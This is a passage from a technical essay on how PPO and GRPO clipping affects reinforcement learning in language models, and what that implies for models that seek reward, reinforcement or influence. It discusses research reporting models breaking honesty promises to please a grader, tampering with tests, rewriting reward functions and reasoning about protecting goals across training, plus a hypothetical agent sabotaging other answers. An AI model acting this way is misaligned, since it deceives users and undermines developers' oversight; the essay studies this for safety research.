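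The figure of 17 also assumes that every token has a probability of at least one in a million in every context. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of Qwen's, this assumption fails wherever one token has a probability above 0.85, which is true of most positions in Park and colleagues' measurements. If the minimum probability is one in ten million, the formula gives a negative number, so it rules nothing out. The training runs are much better evidence for Chen and colleagues' case than the bound is.

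In their runs, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in both cases. When they trained with clipping on harder competition problems, entropy fell but accuracy fluctuated without improving much. Entropy rose without clipping because random updates slightly flatten a policy that is already very uneven. For a choice between two actions, Chen and colleagues show that this happens when the more likely action has a probability above 0.824.

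### Contamination and model strength

Qwen's training data may have included the test problems, in which case random rewards could be bringing out memorized solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, cites evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark whose problems were not in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data cutoff, rewards other than the true ones changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

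Chen and colleagues tested the contamination explanation on other models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs gained about as much from random rewards as the Qwen model did, and QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, made early gains on competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, gained less than the larger version. They conclude that contamination can't account for the effect.

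Two problems make the Llama result less decisive. The paper reports in one passage that both the model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500, but in another it treats the Llama family as clean. The model's answers also had an 8,192-token limit, so part of the gain could come from finishing within that limit more often.

Their own explanation is that stronger models lose less from random rewards. Suppose n of the G answers to a question are correct. With true rewards, before dividing by the group's spread, the correct answers' advantages add up to

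n(G − n) ÷ G

Chen and colleagues calculate that if rewards are coin tosses and n of G answers are correct, the correct answers lose n(G − n) ÷ G of this on average, and the variance of the loss is a quarter of that average. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, the average loss is 4 and the standard deviation is 1. If 14 are correct, the average loss falls to 1.75 and the standard deviation to 0.66.

This can explain why stronger models have smoother training curves, but not why they improve. The average loss equals the total that true rewards would have given, so a stronger model loses less only because it had less to gain. The correct answers are therefore left with an average advantage of zero, however strong the model is.

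### Why accuracy is a poor measure of the drift

Accuracy on this benchmark can rise without the model learning anything. Slides for *Spurious Rewards* report that adding a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points with no training, nearly as much as random rewards did. A model this sensitive could improve after many kinds of change, including a clipping bias or a lucky run of unclipped updates.

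The experiments also differ too much to compare directly. Chen and colleagues note that Oertell and colleagues used a fifth of the learning rate and half the batch size that Shao and colleagues used, along with a different training set and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. *Checking the Checkers* leaves open whether the explanation is clipping, contamination or model strength.

Shao and colleagues showed that random rewards can produce a large gain on one model, and Chen and colleagues showed that such gains don't require clipping. Both results are consistent with the bandit experiment and Park and colleagues' single-update test, which show that clipping favours what a policy already tends to do.

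In ordinary training, reward can outweigh this bias. Park and colleagues removed the upper clip and kept the lower one at 0.2, the setting that most favours a rise in entropy. Entropy rose in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on random rewards but still fell in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on true rewards.

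## What a reinforcement-seeker would want beyond the clip range

Where clipping caps the reinforcement a sample can receive, more reward stops bringing more reinforcement. This is only a fact about gradients for a network without aims, but it would affect the choices of a model that acted to bring about reward or its own reinforcement.

### Selection by behaviour

In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a way to predict which aims training favours. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a model's decisions as the combined result of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that affect its actions. A pattern's influence is how differently the model would act without it. This can be roughly measured by disabling the pattern, for example by setting some of the network's parameters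 to zero, and computing the KL divergence between the action probabilities before and after. Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence.

Suppose one pattern makes the model check its answer to 17 × 24 by a second method. If checked answers are correct more often, training raises the probability of the tokens that begin a check and strengthens the computations that favoured those tokens. The pattern gains influence because of the behaviour it causes, even if nothing in it represents reward.

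The essay calls a pattern an X-seeker, or a motivation, if it favours actions that it predicts will lead to X. This describes behaviour and does not imply that the network contains anything like a desire. Under this definition, even a tendency to close every open bracket is a motivation. Saying that a model "wants" reinforcement is shorthand for this kind of description.

In the simplest version of the theory, actions lead to reward, reward leads to reinforcement, and reinforcement gives the patterns behind those actions more influence once developers deploy the model. Reward alone then determines which patterns are selected, so no pattern can do better than one that maximizes reward. Clipping is one way that standard training algorithms are more complex than this. According to a footnote, the added complexity "doesn't change the picture".

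*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (May 2026) notes that very different motivations can produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in deployment, where new options appear. It also notes that the theory leaves out reflection and cultural transmission between AI systems, either of which might shape motivations more than training does.

### Four kinds of seeker

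Mallen coined the term fitness-seeker for a model that aims at its own influence in deployment, or at something that closely causes it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which Mallen published in January 2026, describes several varieties. Four matter for clipping:

| Kind | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | by the reward it expects on the current episode |
| Return-seeker | each action aims at its own return, whatever happens to the others |
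| Reinforcement-seeker | by how much training will reinforce them |
| Influence-seeker | by how much they will increase its own tendencies' later hold on behaviour |

If an episode has one reward at the end and no discounting, every action's return equals that reward, so a reward-seeker and a return-seeker behave the same way. They behave differently when rewards arrive at several points. If a coding agent earns 1 for passing a test halfway through and 1 for finishing, an action after the test has a return of 1, from finishing, and a return-seeker would choose that action without regard to the first reward.

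Reinforcement-seeking is the form of influence-seeking that training updates affect directly. An influence-seeker may also care about other routes to influence, such as whether developers deploy the model at all. Mallen describes an "honest test" that would separate the two. Developers credibly offer the model a high reward for harmful behaviour, knowing that they will retrain or withdraw it if it accepts. A reward-seeker would accept, as would a reinforcement-seeker that cares only about the next update, provided the reward produces one. A model that wants influence in deployment would refuse, because it would lose that influence by accepting.

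The baseline also means that a sample's reinforcement can change while its return stays the same. In GRPO, if all four answers to a question are correct, each has an advantage of zero. If one had failed, the other three would each have had an advantage of +0.58. A reinforcement-seeker would therefore benefit from sabotaging another answer to the same question, if it could. A return-seeker would gain nothing, because its own return would not change. Mallen lists models that want to outscore other attempts at the same task as a further kind of fitness-seeker.

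### Mallen's argument from clipping

*Fitness-Seekers* argues in a footnote that clipping could favour influence-seeking over return-seeking, because past a certain point a higher return no longer brings more selection. A pattern that maximizes expected return would still give up a good chance of a moderate return for a small chance of an enormous one. Training would reinforce that trade less than the return suggests, so the pattern would lose influence to one that aimed directly at its own influence.

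Two of the footnote's statements about PPO need correcting. The footnote calls the mechanism "advantage clipping", but PPO clips the ratio and leaves the advantage unchanged. If PPO clipped advantages to between −1 and +1, an advantage of 50 would have the same effect as an advantage of 1, even on the first gradient step. Ratio clipping has no effect on that step, and a sample with a larger advantage still has more weight relative to other samples until it reaches its cap.

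Large steps, momentum and other samples can all move a ratio past the clip range. This contradicts another claim in the footnote, that clipping keeps action probabilities from changing by more than a certain amount per step, usually around 20%. That 20% is relative to the old probability, not 20 percentage points.

The essay's main text also mentions gradient clipping, which usually scales down the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a threshold. This shrinks the contribution of every sample in a minibatch by the same proportion, so a sample with twice the advantage still contributes twice as much.

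With these corrections, the core of the argument holds for training that takes several steps on a batch. *An Adaptive Clipping Approach for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2018) described the same effect long before the debate about motivations. It reported that updates are more likely to vanish in states with large advantages than in states with small ones, and treated this as a defect because states with large advantages offer the most improvement.

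Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the argument a more exact basis. They show that if a trait is visible in the text of an answer, its average level changes in one training step by

change in trait level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the trait's score in an answer, and ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The general form of this result is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Reward affects the trait only by affecting ω. For example, if 10% of answers contain a gamble and the step raises their probability by a fifth, the covariance is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02. Gambling then rises to 12% of answers, whether the winning gambles earned a reward of 5 or 5,000.

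The researchers checked the equation by training a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions that came with a hint, with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. The probability ratios closely tracked the model's growing tendency to follow wrong hints. When at least half of the training hints were correct, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate evaluation. This supports ω as the right measure of selection, but the experiment did not test whether clipping limits ω.

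PPO's clipping may limit ω only loosely, because ω compares the probabilities of whole answers, while PPO clips each token separately. If the probabilities of ten tokens each rise by a fifth, the probability of the whole sequence rises by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. Mallen's argument therefore applies best to a choice that depends on one or two tokens, such as a choice between plans that the model makes with a single word.

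### A sure option or a gamble

Suppose a model must choose between two ways of doing a task that a reward model will score. The sure option always has an advantage of +1. The gamble has an advantage of +4 or −1, with equal chance, so its expected advantage is

½ × 4 + ½ × (−1) = 1.5

A return-seeker that values return without limit picks the gamble. So does a reward-seeker, if the score is the episode's only reward.

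Now suppose that training continues until every sample sits exactly at its cap, a ratio of 1.2 for a positive advantage and 0.8 for a negative one. Measured as a change in log-probability, the sure option gains 0.182. The gamble's expected change is

½ × 0.182 + ½ × (−0.223) = −0.020

A reinforcement-seeker therefore picks the sure option. The gamble loses probability on average, even though its expected return is higher.

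| What the model values | Sure option | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return, without limit | 1 | 1.5 | gamble |
| Return, clamped between −1 and +1 | 1 | 0 | sure option |
| Sigmoid of return | 0.73 | 0.63 | sure option |
| Reinforcement, with every sample at its cap | +0.182 | −0.020 | sure option |

The table measures return from a baseline of 0. The sigmoid, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), is a smooth curve that flattens towards 0 and 1.

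The result assumes that both options start with a probability below 0.833, since an option that starts higher can't reach the upper cap. It also assumes that training reaches the caps without overshooting them, that other samples don't change either option's probability, and that the baseline stays at 0.

Without that last assumption, the answer can reverse. Suppose the policy only ever takes one of these two options, and the baseline equals its average return. If the policy sometimes gambles, its average return is above 1. The sure option then has a negative advantage, and its samples fall to the lower cap, a change of −0.223. The gamble's change is still −0.020, because its win remains above the baseline and its loss below, so a reinforcement-seeker would now gamble. The original result holds only if the policy's other answers are poor enough to keep the average below the sure option's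 return.

The training recipe matters too. The two-action policy from the earlier examples (old probability 0.1, ε = 0.2, step size 0.05) shows how, with the baseline at 0 and the calculation run separately for each option:

| Training on the batch | Sure option | Gamble | Reinforcement-seeker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | +0.040 | +0.060 | gamble |
| Five steps, no clipping | +0.215 | +0.420 | gamble |
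| Five steps, with clipping | +0.215 | +0.075 | sure option |
| Exactly at the caps | +0.182 | −0.020 | sure option |

With five clipped steps, the winning gamble's ratio overshoots to 1.41. This makes the gamble's expected change positive, but the sure option still does better. With one step per batch, clipping never takes effect, and a reinforcement-seeker makes the same choice as a return-seeker.

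### What the model might come to value

If training does favour one of these motivations, which is a separate question, the clipping argument leaves three candidates: influence itself, return with a bounded value, and reward without limit.

The best argument for influence-seeking is that any substitute for it fails under some training recipes. In the gamble example, the choice that brings the most reinforcement depends on the number of steps per batch, the clip range and the baseline. A model that maximized return would choose wrongly under some recipes, as would one with a fixed aversion to gambles. A model that aimed at reinforcement and predicted it correctly would choose well under all of them. Mallen adds that pressures other than clipping, including developers' own selection among models, could also produce influence-seeking.

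To choose correctly, a reinforcement-seeker would need to estimate its own token probabilities, the baseline, the clip range and how often training will reuse the sample. This is difficult because it observes none of these while it writes an answer. A return-seeker only needs to estimate how well the answer will score.

A model that places a bounded value on return would avoid most of this difficulty. Mallen considers it quite plausible that a model would still care about return but become insensitive to its scale, maximizing the expected value of u(return), where u is a function that rises and then levels off, such as a sigmoid or a clamp. Such a model would make roughly the right choices under clipping without knowing anything about PPO, because it wouldn't give up a secure moderate return for a small chance of a huge one.

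How well this works depends on where u, the model's value for return, levels off. Suppose u has a lower limit of −1 and stops rising at c, where c is between 1 and 4. The gamble is then worth (c − 1) ÷ 2 to the model and the sure option is worth 1, so the model picks the sure option if c is below 3 and the gamble if c is above 3. A bound of 1,000 would not change any choice with ordinary rewards.

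Even a well-placed bound would not make a fixed u match reinforcement exactly. If every sample ends at its cap, reinforcement depends only on whether a return is above or below the baseline, and the baseline moves as the policy improves. When a score of 5 goes from better than average to worse, training starts to penalize answers that earn it, but a fixed u would still assign them the same value.

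The remaining possibility is that the model keeps valuing reward without limit. The strongest argument for this is that the cap seldom changes which choice brings more reinforcement. Some training recipes take only one gradient step per batch, others use methods without a cap, and even narrow caps can be exceeded and may affect very few tokens.

Pass-or-fail rewards strengthen this case. If an answer can earn only 1 or 0, its expected value under any increasing function u is

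p · u(1) + (1 − p) · u(0)

where p is the chance of success. This rises with p whatever the shape of u, so a bounded and an unbounded return-seeker always make the same choice. A reinforcement-seeker on the same question also wants p to be as high as possible, given a fixed baseline between 0 and 1. Choices like the gamble arise only when rewards take at least three values, as they do with reward models, partial credit or penalties for length.

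Much of today's training therefore does little to penalize a model for valuing reward without limit, because the model rarely faces the trade-offs that would reveal this. The lack of a limit could matter later. A model trained only on pass-or-fail tasks might get its first chance at an extreme reward in deployment, and its training would not have shown whether it would take a large risk for that reward.

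For current language-model recipes, unlimited value seems the strongest of the three accounts of what clipping itself selects for, because clipping does so little to discourage it. In training with graded rewards and many passes over each batch, a bounded value for return is the simpler adaptation, and pursuing reinforcement directly would have an advantage only if the model could predict the details of its own training.

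### What satiation would mean

A reinforcement-seeking model that reached the cap on one batch would want more on the next, because each new batch resets the ratios to about 1 and the same action's probability can then rise by another fifth.

Such a model would prefer frequent, reliable success to rare large wins. If an action starts at a probability of 0.01 and reaches its cap in ten successive batches, its probability rises to 0.062. A single win, however large, raises it only to 0.012. Reliability also matters because, when every sample reaches its cap, a failure lowers an action's log-probability slightly more than a success raises it. The action therefore needs a 55% chance of beating the baseline for its expected change in log-probability to be positive. Clip-higher, with an upper limit of 1.28, lowers this to 47%.

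A reinforcement-seeker has even less reason to gamble on an action that the model already takes nearly every time. A token with a probability of 0.95 can gain at most 0.051 in log-probability, but can lose 0.223 before it reaches its lower cap. Even if every success raised its probability to 1, it would need an 81% chance of beating the baseline to break even.

A reinforcement-seeker would be indifferent to reward beyond the cap. The sample's gradient there is zero rather than negative, so the model would have no reason to seek or refuse a score of 50 when 5 was enough. But if a value model learns to predict the higher scores, the baseline rises, and ordinary successes may later count as failures. A reinforcement-seeker that looked several batches ahead would therefore have some reason to avoid raising the baseline, while one that cared only about the current action would not.

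A reinforcement-seeker would still want more samples. Extra samples of the same action in the same context don't raise the cap within a batch, because they share one old probability. But samples in later batches, or in contexts that rely on other parts of the network, would bring new reinforcement. A coding agent that could choose its own subtasks might therefore break a job into many small pieces on which it expected to succeed, if each piece earned its own reward.

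*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Mallen, Redwood Research, March 2026) proposes deliberately giving an AI system most of what it wants, as long as developers don't catch it undermining their control. To find out how much is enough, developers would offer the system a choice between a guaranteed payment and a lottery, such as a 99% chance of its favorite inexpensive outcome, and adjust the payment until the system had no clear preference.

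A variant of this test could distinguish the kinds of seeker. Suppose the lottery gives an even chance of a prize or a return of −1. For a model that values return without limit, the lottery is worth a guaranteed return of 1.5 if the prize is 4 and 49.5 if the prize is 100. For a model whose value levels off at 3, it is worth a guaranteed return of 1 in both cases. If the model's choices stopped changing as the prize grew, that would be evidence of a bound, but it wouldn't show whether the model values return or reinforcement. The model would also have to believe the offer and reveal its preferences. When Mallen tried a small version on Claude 4.6 Opus, with donations to charity as the main payment, the model largely denied having preferences of the relevant kind.

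A satiated system might also put in less effort. The essay gives the example of a coding agent that keeps working after its tenth failed test because of a drive for reward. If reward no longer depends on the next attempt, the agent could stop because it prefers to finish quickly. Similarly, once a reinforcement-seeker expected an answer to reach the cap, its other motivations would decide whether it improved the answer further. The work might get better if it genuinely wanted to help, or worse if it was hostile to its developers.

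Developers could easily satisfy some reinforcement-seeking models. Mallen suggests that if a model wanted positive updates but didn't care which copy received them, developers could compute the updates and then not deploy the result. This would not satisfy a model that wanted to influence how the deployed system behaves. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) likewise says that models that seek influence in deployment are harder to satisfy than other fitness-seekers, especially if they want to do the most important work.

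Once training ends, an influence-seeker might have little left to gain in the near term except keeping its place in the deployed model. Mallen regards this as a risk because a small concern for longer-term influence could dominate its decisions once that near-term goal was met.

### When actions in one episode have different interests

Mallen calls actions "terminal allies" if they unconditionally work towards the same thing. A reward-seeker's actions in an episode are all allies because they serve the same reward, whereas each of a return-seeker's actions serves only its own return. This makes no practical difference when there is a single final reward, but the essay suggests that clipping each action separately could change that.

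For a strict return-seeker it would not, because clipping changes reinforcement and leaves return alone. The conflict arises if each action aims at its own reinforcement. Take training that makes one pass over a batch, where other samples may have moved a token's ratio before training reaches it. The table gives the expected weight on ∇log π for tokens in the same episode, depending on whether the episode ends in the sure option or the gamble:

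| Ratio when training reaches the token | Sure option (+1) | Gamble (+4 or −1) | Better for this token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | gamble |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | gamble |
| 1.3 | 0 | −0.65 | sure option |

The token at 0.7 can gain from a win but loses nothing from a failure, because clipping has removed its downward gradient. The token at 1.3 can only lose, and only from a failure. Both belong to the same episode and receive the same advantage, but a model that sought reinforcement for each action separately would favor risk at the first token and caution at the second. If later actions could still change how the episode ended, such a model might start a cautious plan and then abandon it for a risky one.

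Different caps don't always produce a conflict between tokens. If the episode can only pass or fail, a higher chance of success brings the first two tokens more reinforcement and makes a penalty less likely for the third. A conflict arises only when the order of possible endings, from most to least reinforcing, differs between tokens, which again requires rewards with more than two values. GSPO would remove this source of conflict because it gives every token in an answer the same ratio.

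The model would also have to know which of its actions were in which position. It writes the answer before training moves the ratios, so it could only guess, perhaps from how common a phrase is in its other answers. Mallen doubts that selfishness on this scale is likely when an action is a single token, because one token leaves little room for the necessary computation. Such selfishness is easier to imagine in an agent whose actions are whole messages or commands, but PPO and GRPO, as language-model developers usually apply them, still clip those actions token by token.

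## Whether training could produce a motivation shaped by the cap

A model trained with clipping might still come to value its own influence, return up to some bound, or reward without limit. The cap can lead training to favor one of these only if rewards often exceed it and the reinforcement it prevents is enough to change a general tendency. A model might also become cautious without valuing any of them, because training reinforced its cautious choices more.

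### Whether there is surplus reward to ignore

GRPO limits advantages before clipping plays any part. Its normalization makes the advantages in a group of G answers average 0 and their squares average 1. Suppose one answer has an advantage of a. The other G − 1 advantages must add up to −a, and the squares of numbers with that sum add up to at least a² ÷ (G − 1). All the squares together add up to G, so

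a² + a² ÷ (G − 1) ≤ G

a ≤ √(G − 1)

For a group of 16, the limit is 3.87, or 3.75 under the other convention for the standard deviation. It holds for any rewards, graded or pass-or-fail, and an answer reaches it only if all the others receive the same reward.

With pass-or-fail rewards, an advantage of 3.87 is common on hard questions. If a model solves a question 5% of the time, 37% of its groups of 16 contain exactly one correct answer, which gets that advantage. In the two-action example, an advantage this large crosses a cap of 1.2 on the second step, so the clip often cuts off part of its effect. But the advantage is large only because the other 15 answers failed. The correct answer still can't earn a reward above 1, so a model that had stopped caring about reward above some level would have no surplus to turn down.

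Graded rewards allow a surplus, but dividing by the group's spread removes much of its effect. Suppose 15 of 16 answers take a sure option worth 1, and the other takes a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 1. The gamble's advantage is +3.87 if it wins and −3.87 if it loses, whether the prize is 4 or 4,000. On the first gradient step, where clipping has no effect, the gamble therefore receives no net reinforcement on average.

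The size of the prize matters more when gambling is common. If 8 of the 16 answers gamble and 4 of those 8 win, the gambles' average advantage is +0.14 for a prize of 4 and +0.56 for a prize of 100. The average stays below 0.58 however large the prize is.

GRPO would therefore push a model towards placing a bounded value on return, even without clipping. If researchers found that a GRPO-trained model ignored very large prizes, they couldn't attribute this to clipping without ruling out GRPO's normalization as the cause.

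Surplus reward has its full effect in methods that don't divide by the spread of rewards. Under Dr. GRPO, the lone winner's advantage is 2.8 for a prize of 4 and 3,749 for a prize of 4,000. Standardizing over a whole batch is an intermediate case, because it limits the advantage to a value that depends on the batch size, about 90 for 8,192 answers. Mallen's argument from clipping is strongest for methods like these, provided they also use graded rewards and take several steps per batch.

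### Whether the pressure could shape a general motive

The cap applies to each token separately and mostly affects unlikely ones, but a choice of strategy usually spans many tokens. How tightly the cap limits a strategy depends on how many of those tokens were uncertain.

Suppose a model introduces a risky shortcut with a five-token phrase whose tokens have probabilities of 0.05, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99. At ε = 0.2, only the first can reach its upper cap. Even if the other four became certain, the probability of the whole phrase would rise only 46%, from 0.041 to 0.060, when the first token hit its cap. The probability of a phrase of ten unlikely tokens could rise about sixfold if each token reached its cap.

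The clip can therefore restrain a strategy that depends on one unlikely word, even if it affects only a fraction of a percent of all tokens. MiniMax's researchers found such words beyond the cap, including "However" and "Wait". A general attitude to risk is harder to restrain, because a model can start a risky plan with many different words in many contexts. Each has its own cap, and all of those samples update shared parameters.

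The pressure also has to last long enough. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the training of a language model, gives a formula for how quickly GRPO spreads a behaviour. Let p be the fraction of answers that show the behaviour and L its log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Then

rate of change of L ≈ 2κη · g · p(1 − p)

Here g is how far the behaviour's rewards exceed those of the alternatives, in within-group standard deviations, and κη sets the speed of learning. The factor p(1 − p) makes rare behaviours slow to spread. If g stays constant, a behaviour that starts in 1% of answers takes about eight times as long to reach half of answers as one that starts in 10%. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also describes a rich-get-richer pattern that depends on the model's starting point.

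The Beam researchers predicted behaviour after reinforcement learning more accurately from p and g together than from p alone. Their formula has no term for clipping. To favour one motive over another, the cap would have to create a difference in reinforcement that the rewards alone don't explain.

That difference is zero wherever the two motives lead to the same choice, as they do on pass-or-fail questions. If one question in a hundred involves a real gamble, the average difference is a hundredth of the difference on that question, and the change takes about a hundred times as long. A long training run might still be enough, but stronger pressures will act on the model throughout.

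A motive must also affect some of the sampled answers before training can select it. In a simulation, Soubki and colleagues gave each possible answer a fixed trait and varied both how common the trait was and how strongly it correlated with quality. Traits became more common if they correlated positively with reward and less common if they correlated negatively. A trait that no answer had could not spread, however useful it would have been. Similarly, an aim of being reinforced would need to guide some answers before clipping could favour it.

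A general motive does have one advantage over a collection of local habits, which is that practice on one task can help on others. *Physics of RL*, a post that models the emergence of reward-seeking, sorts answers into those that reason about reward and those that don't. On each type of task,

expected reward = p · (reward with such reasoning) + (1 − p) · (reward without it)

where p is now the fraction of answers that reason about reward. Training raises p when such reasoning earns more, but also improves the skills the model uses without it. On a single task, reward-seeking wins if it starts with a lead and the other skills improve slowly, or if it improves much faster than they do.

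If reasoning about reward carries over from one task to another and local skills mostly don't, training on more tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to win. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more tasks this takes, and the relation is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that local skills don't help in answers that include reasoning about reward. One commenter objected that if reward-seeking depends on local skills, it may only add overhead, and continuing to improve those skills would work better.

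*Physics of RL* doesn't discuss clipping, but its reasoning suggests the strongest argument that training could produce a motive shaped by the cap. Developers often use the same clipping rule for every task in a run, so a model adapted to that rule could use the adaptation on every task, while a rule of thumb about one kind of gamble would help on few. But the adaptation would help only on tasks where the cap changes which choice training reinforces more.

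Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common. These measurements provide a common way to test arguments about how traits spread, most of which have so far been qualitative. To measure the clip's contribution, researchers could repeat Park and colleagues' single-update test with and without clipping, but measure how often the model gambles instead of measuring its entropy.

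### A habit or a goal

The cap could shape a model even if the model does not represent it. Turner's 2022 argument about reward applies almost unchanged. Suppose an AI system gets a reward only when it reaches a certain place, and that place contains the only red object. Training then selects for reaching the place and for reaching red objects exactly as strongly as for getting reward. Turner adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

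Similarly, if clipping causes cautious choices to be reinforced more, it selects for anything that produces those choices. A habit of taking the sure option would do as well as a habit of working out which option training will reinforce more. A model that habitually takes the sure option could behave in training as if it placed a bounded value on return.

In December 2025, Turner withdrew one of the 2022 arguments, which was that reward-seeking would have to develop early in training, before an agent knew anything about reward. Language models already understand reward from their pretraining text, so they may have thoughts about it from the start, and training can reinforce those thoughts. The same is true of clipping, which the pretraining text probably also describes.

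Turner now thinks it more likely that training will produce a model that values the reward signal itself, but still predicts that this won't happen spontaneously. In Turner's view, a model that hardcodes test answers is exploiting a badly specified task, which doesn't show that it wants reward. Turner also cites an Anthropic experiment that nudged Claude towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

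Some commenters thought this distinction left out an important middle case. One suggested that models like OpenAI's o3 "want" to solve the task, where "task" means something closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, and can include tampering with the tests. Such a model could be partly a fitness-seeker without being a pure reward optimizer. Another commenter asked how much of this behaviour comes from pass-or-fail rewards, and whether models trained on real-valued rewards would learn to maximize them.

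That second question matters most for the cap, since pass-or-fail tasks never offer a choice between a moderate reward and a very large one.

Mallen's behavioral selection model also allows for habits. Mallen calls a patchwork of them a kludge, meaning a set of aims tuned to score well on the training tasks, and treats kludges as an alternative to fitness-seeking. If the two lead to identical behavior in training, selection can't favor one over the other. Which one emerges then depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, roughly how readily the network and its training produce each one. A habit of caution seems more likely on these grounds, because a network can develop it without understanding PPO.

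The difference would show up in new situations. Mallen expects a kludge to be poor at pursuing strategies unlike any in its training, whereas a coherent reward-seeker could look for creative ways to get reward. A cautious habit might disappear when a gamble looked unfamiliar, while a reinforcement-seeker would stay cautious only as long as it predicted that caution would bring more reinforcement.

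There is some evidence that models can reason about reinforcement. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts in which the language model GLM-5.3 considers, without prompting, how its actions might affect later versions of itself. In some, it reasons that training could reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely, and it takes this into account when choosing what to do. GLM-5.3 appears to believe that the goals it is protecting match its developer's intentions.

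This reasoning is about the direction of an update, but to adapt to the cap, a model would also have to estimate the update's size. It is still the closest observed behaviour to reinforcement-seeking, because the model treats reinforcement as a consequence to consider separately from reward. The researchers saw it only occasionally, in ordinary behavioural evaluations.

### Experiments on whether models pursue reward

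*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model follow reward. Whenever the grader (the automated process that scores a model's answers) rewards helpfulness, a model motivated to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one motivated to help its users. The researchers distinguished the two motivations by changing the model's beliefs.

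Two copies of a model were each trained on about 20 million tokens of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If a copy then wrote in the style it believed the grader preferred, it was siding with the grader over users. Earlier attempts with a single authority had failed because models assumed the other authorities wanted the same thing.

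To check their method, the researchers first trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

They then tested checkpoints, saved at different stages, from a run of o3 that trained for capabilities and included no safety training. One task forced a choice between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to finish the work:

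| Checkpoint | Broke the promise if the grader preferred completion | Broke it if the grader preferred honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The later checkpoint had already broken its promise nearly 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the large change came from documents describing a grader that valued honesty. On 14 coding evaluations, checkpoints also sided with the grader more as training went on. Results changed much less in comparisons between authorities other than the grader.

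In a second experiment, Højmark and colleagues used a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that had been trained specifically to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results weaken the claim that reward leaves only narrow habits, because a fixed coding habit wouldn't change when the model's beliefs about its grader changed. But the documents described only which behaviour the grader rewarded, not how much reward it gave, so a model would have followed the grader whether it valued influence, bounded return or unlimited reward. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that uses it to gain something else.

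The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, but did not find it. The difference could come from the models, the amount of training or the tasks, and one failed replication isn't enough to tell which. It is still some evidence that this kind of training doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

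None of these experiments compared the attitude to risk of the same model trained with and without clipping. The theories describe what would make such an attitude spread, but whether clipping has ever produced one in a language model is an open question.

### A test that would separate the answers

A direct test would train copies of one model on choices between a sure option and a gamble, using a different clipping rule for each copy. The sure option would pay 1, and the gamble would pay 4 or −1 with equal chance. The two-action example (old probability 0.1, step size 0.05) predicts these average changes in log-probability after five steps on a batch:

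| Training rule | Sure option | Gamble | Better reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, upper limit 1.2 | +0.215 | +0.075 | sure option |
| Clip-higher, upper limit 1.28 | +0.215 | +0.075 | sure option |
| CISPO, weight limit 1.2 | +0.215 | +0.320 | gamble |
| No clipping | +0.215 | +0.420 | gamble |

PPO and clip-higher give the same figures because the winning gamble's second step pushes its ratio past both limits. If the ratios were exactly at their caps, clip-higher would give the gamble +0.012 instead of −0.020, which is still far below the sure option.

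Several details of the set-up could spoil the comparison:

- The baseline has to stay at 0, since one that followed the model's average return could reverse the prediction.
- Dividing by the group's spread would encourage caution under every rule and hide the clip's effect.
- Steps must be short relative to the prize. With a prize of 20, the first step alone would take the winning ratio to 2.15, and the gamble would be better reinforced even under PPO.
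- A further set of copies should take one step per batch. The four rules are then identical, so any differences between those copies would show how much runs vary by chance.

If copies trained with PPO gambled as often as copies trained without clipping, the cap would have had no effect on risk-taking in this setting, and there would be no motive to explain. If they gambled less, the next stage would change what they believed about their training while leaving the training itself unchanged. Each copy that had learned to take the sure option could learn that developers had removed the clip:

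| What the model has learned | After learning that the clip is gone | Offered an unfamiliar kind of gamble |
|---|---|---|
| To seek reinforcement | switches to the gamble | depends on the clip it believes is in use |
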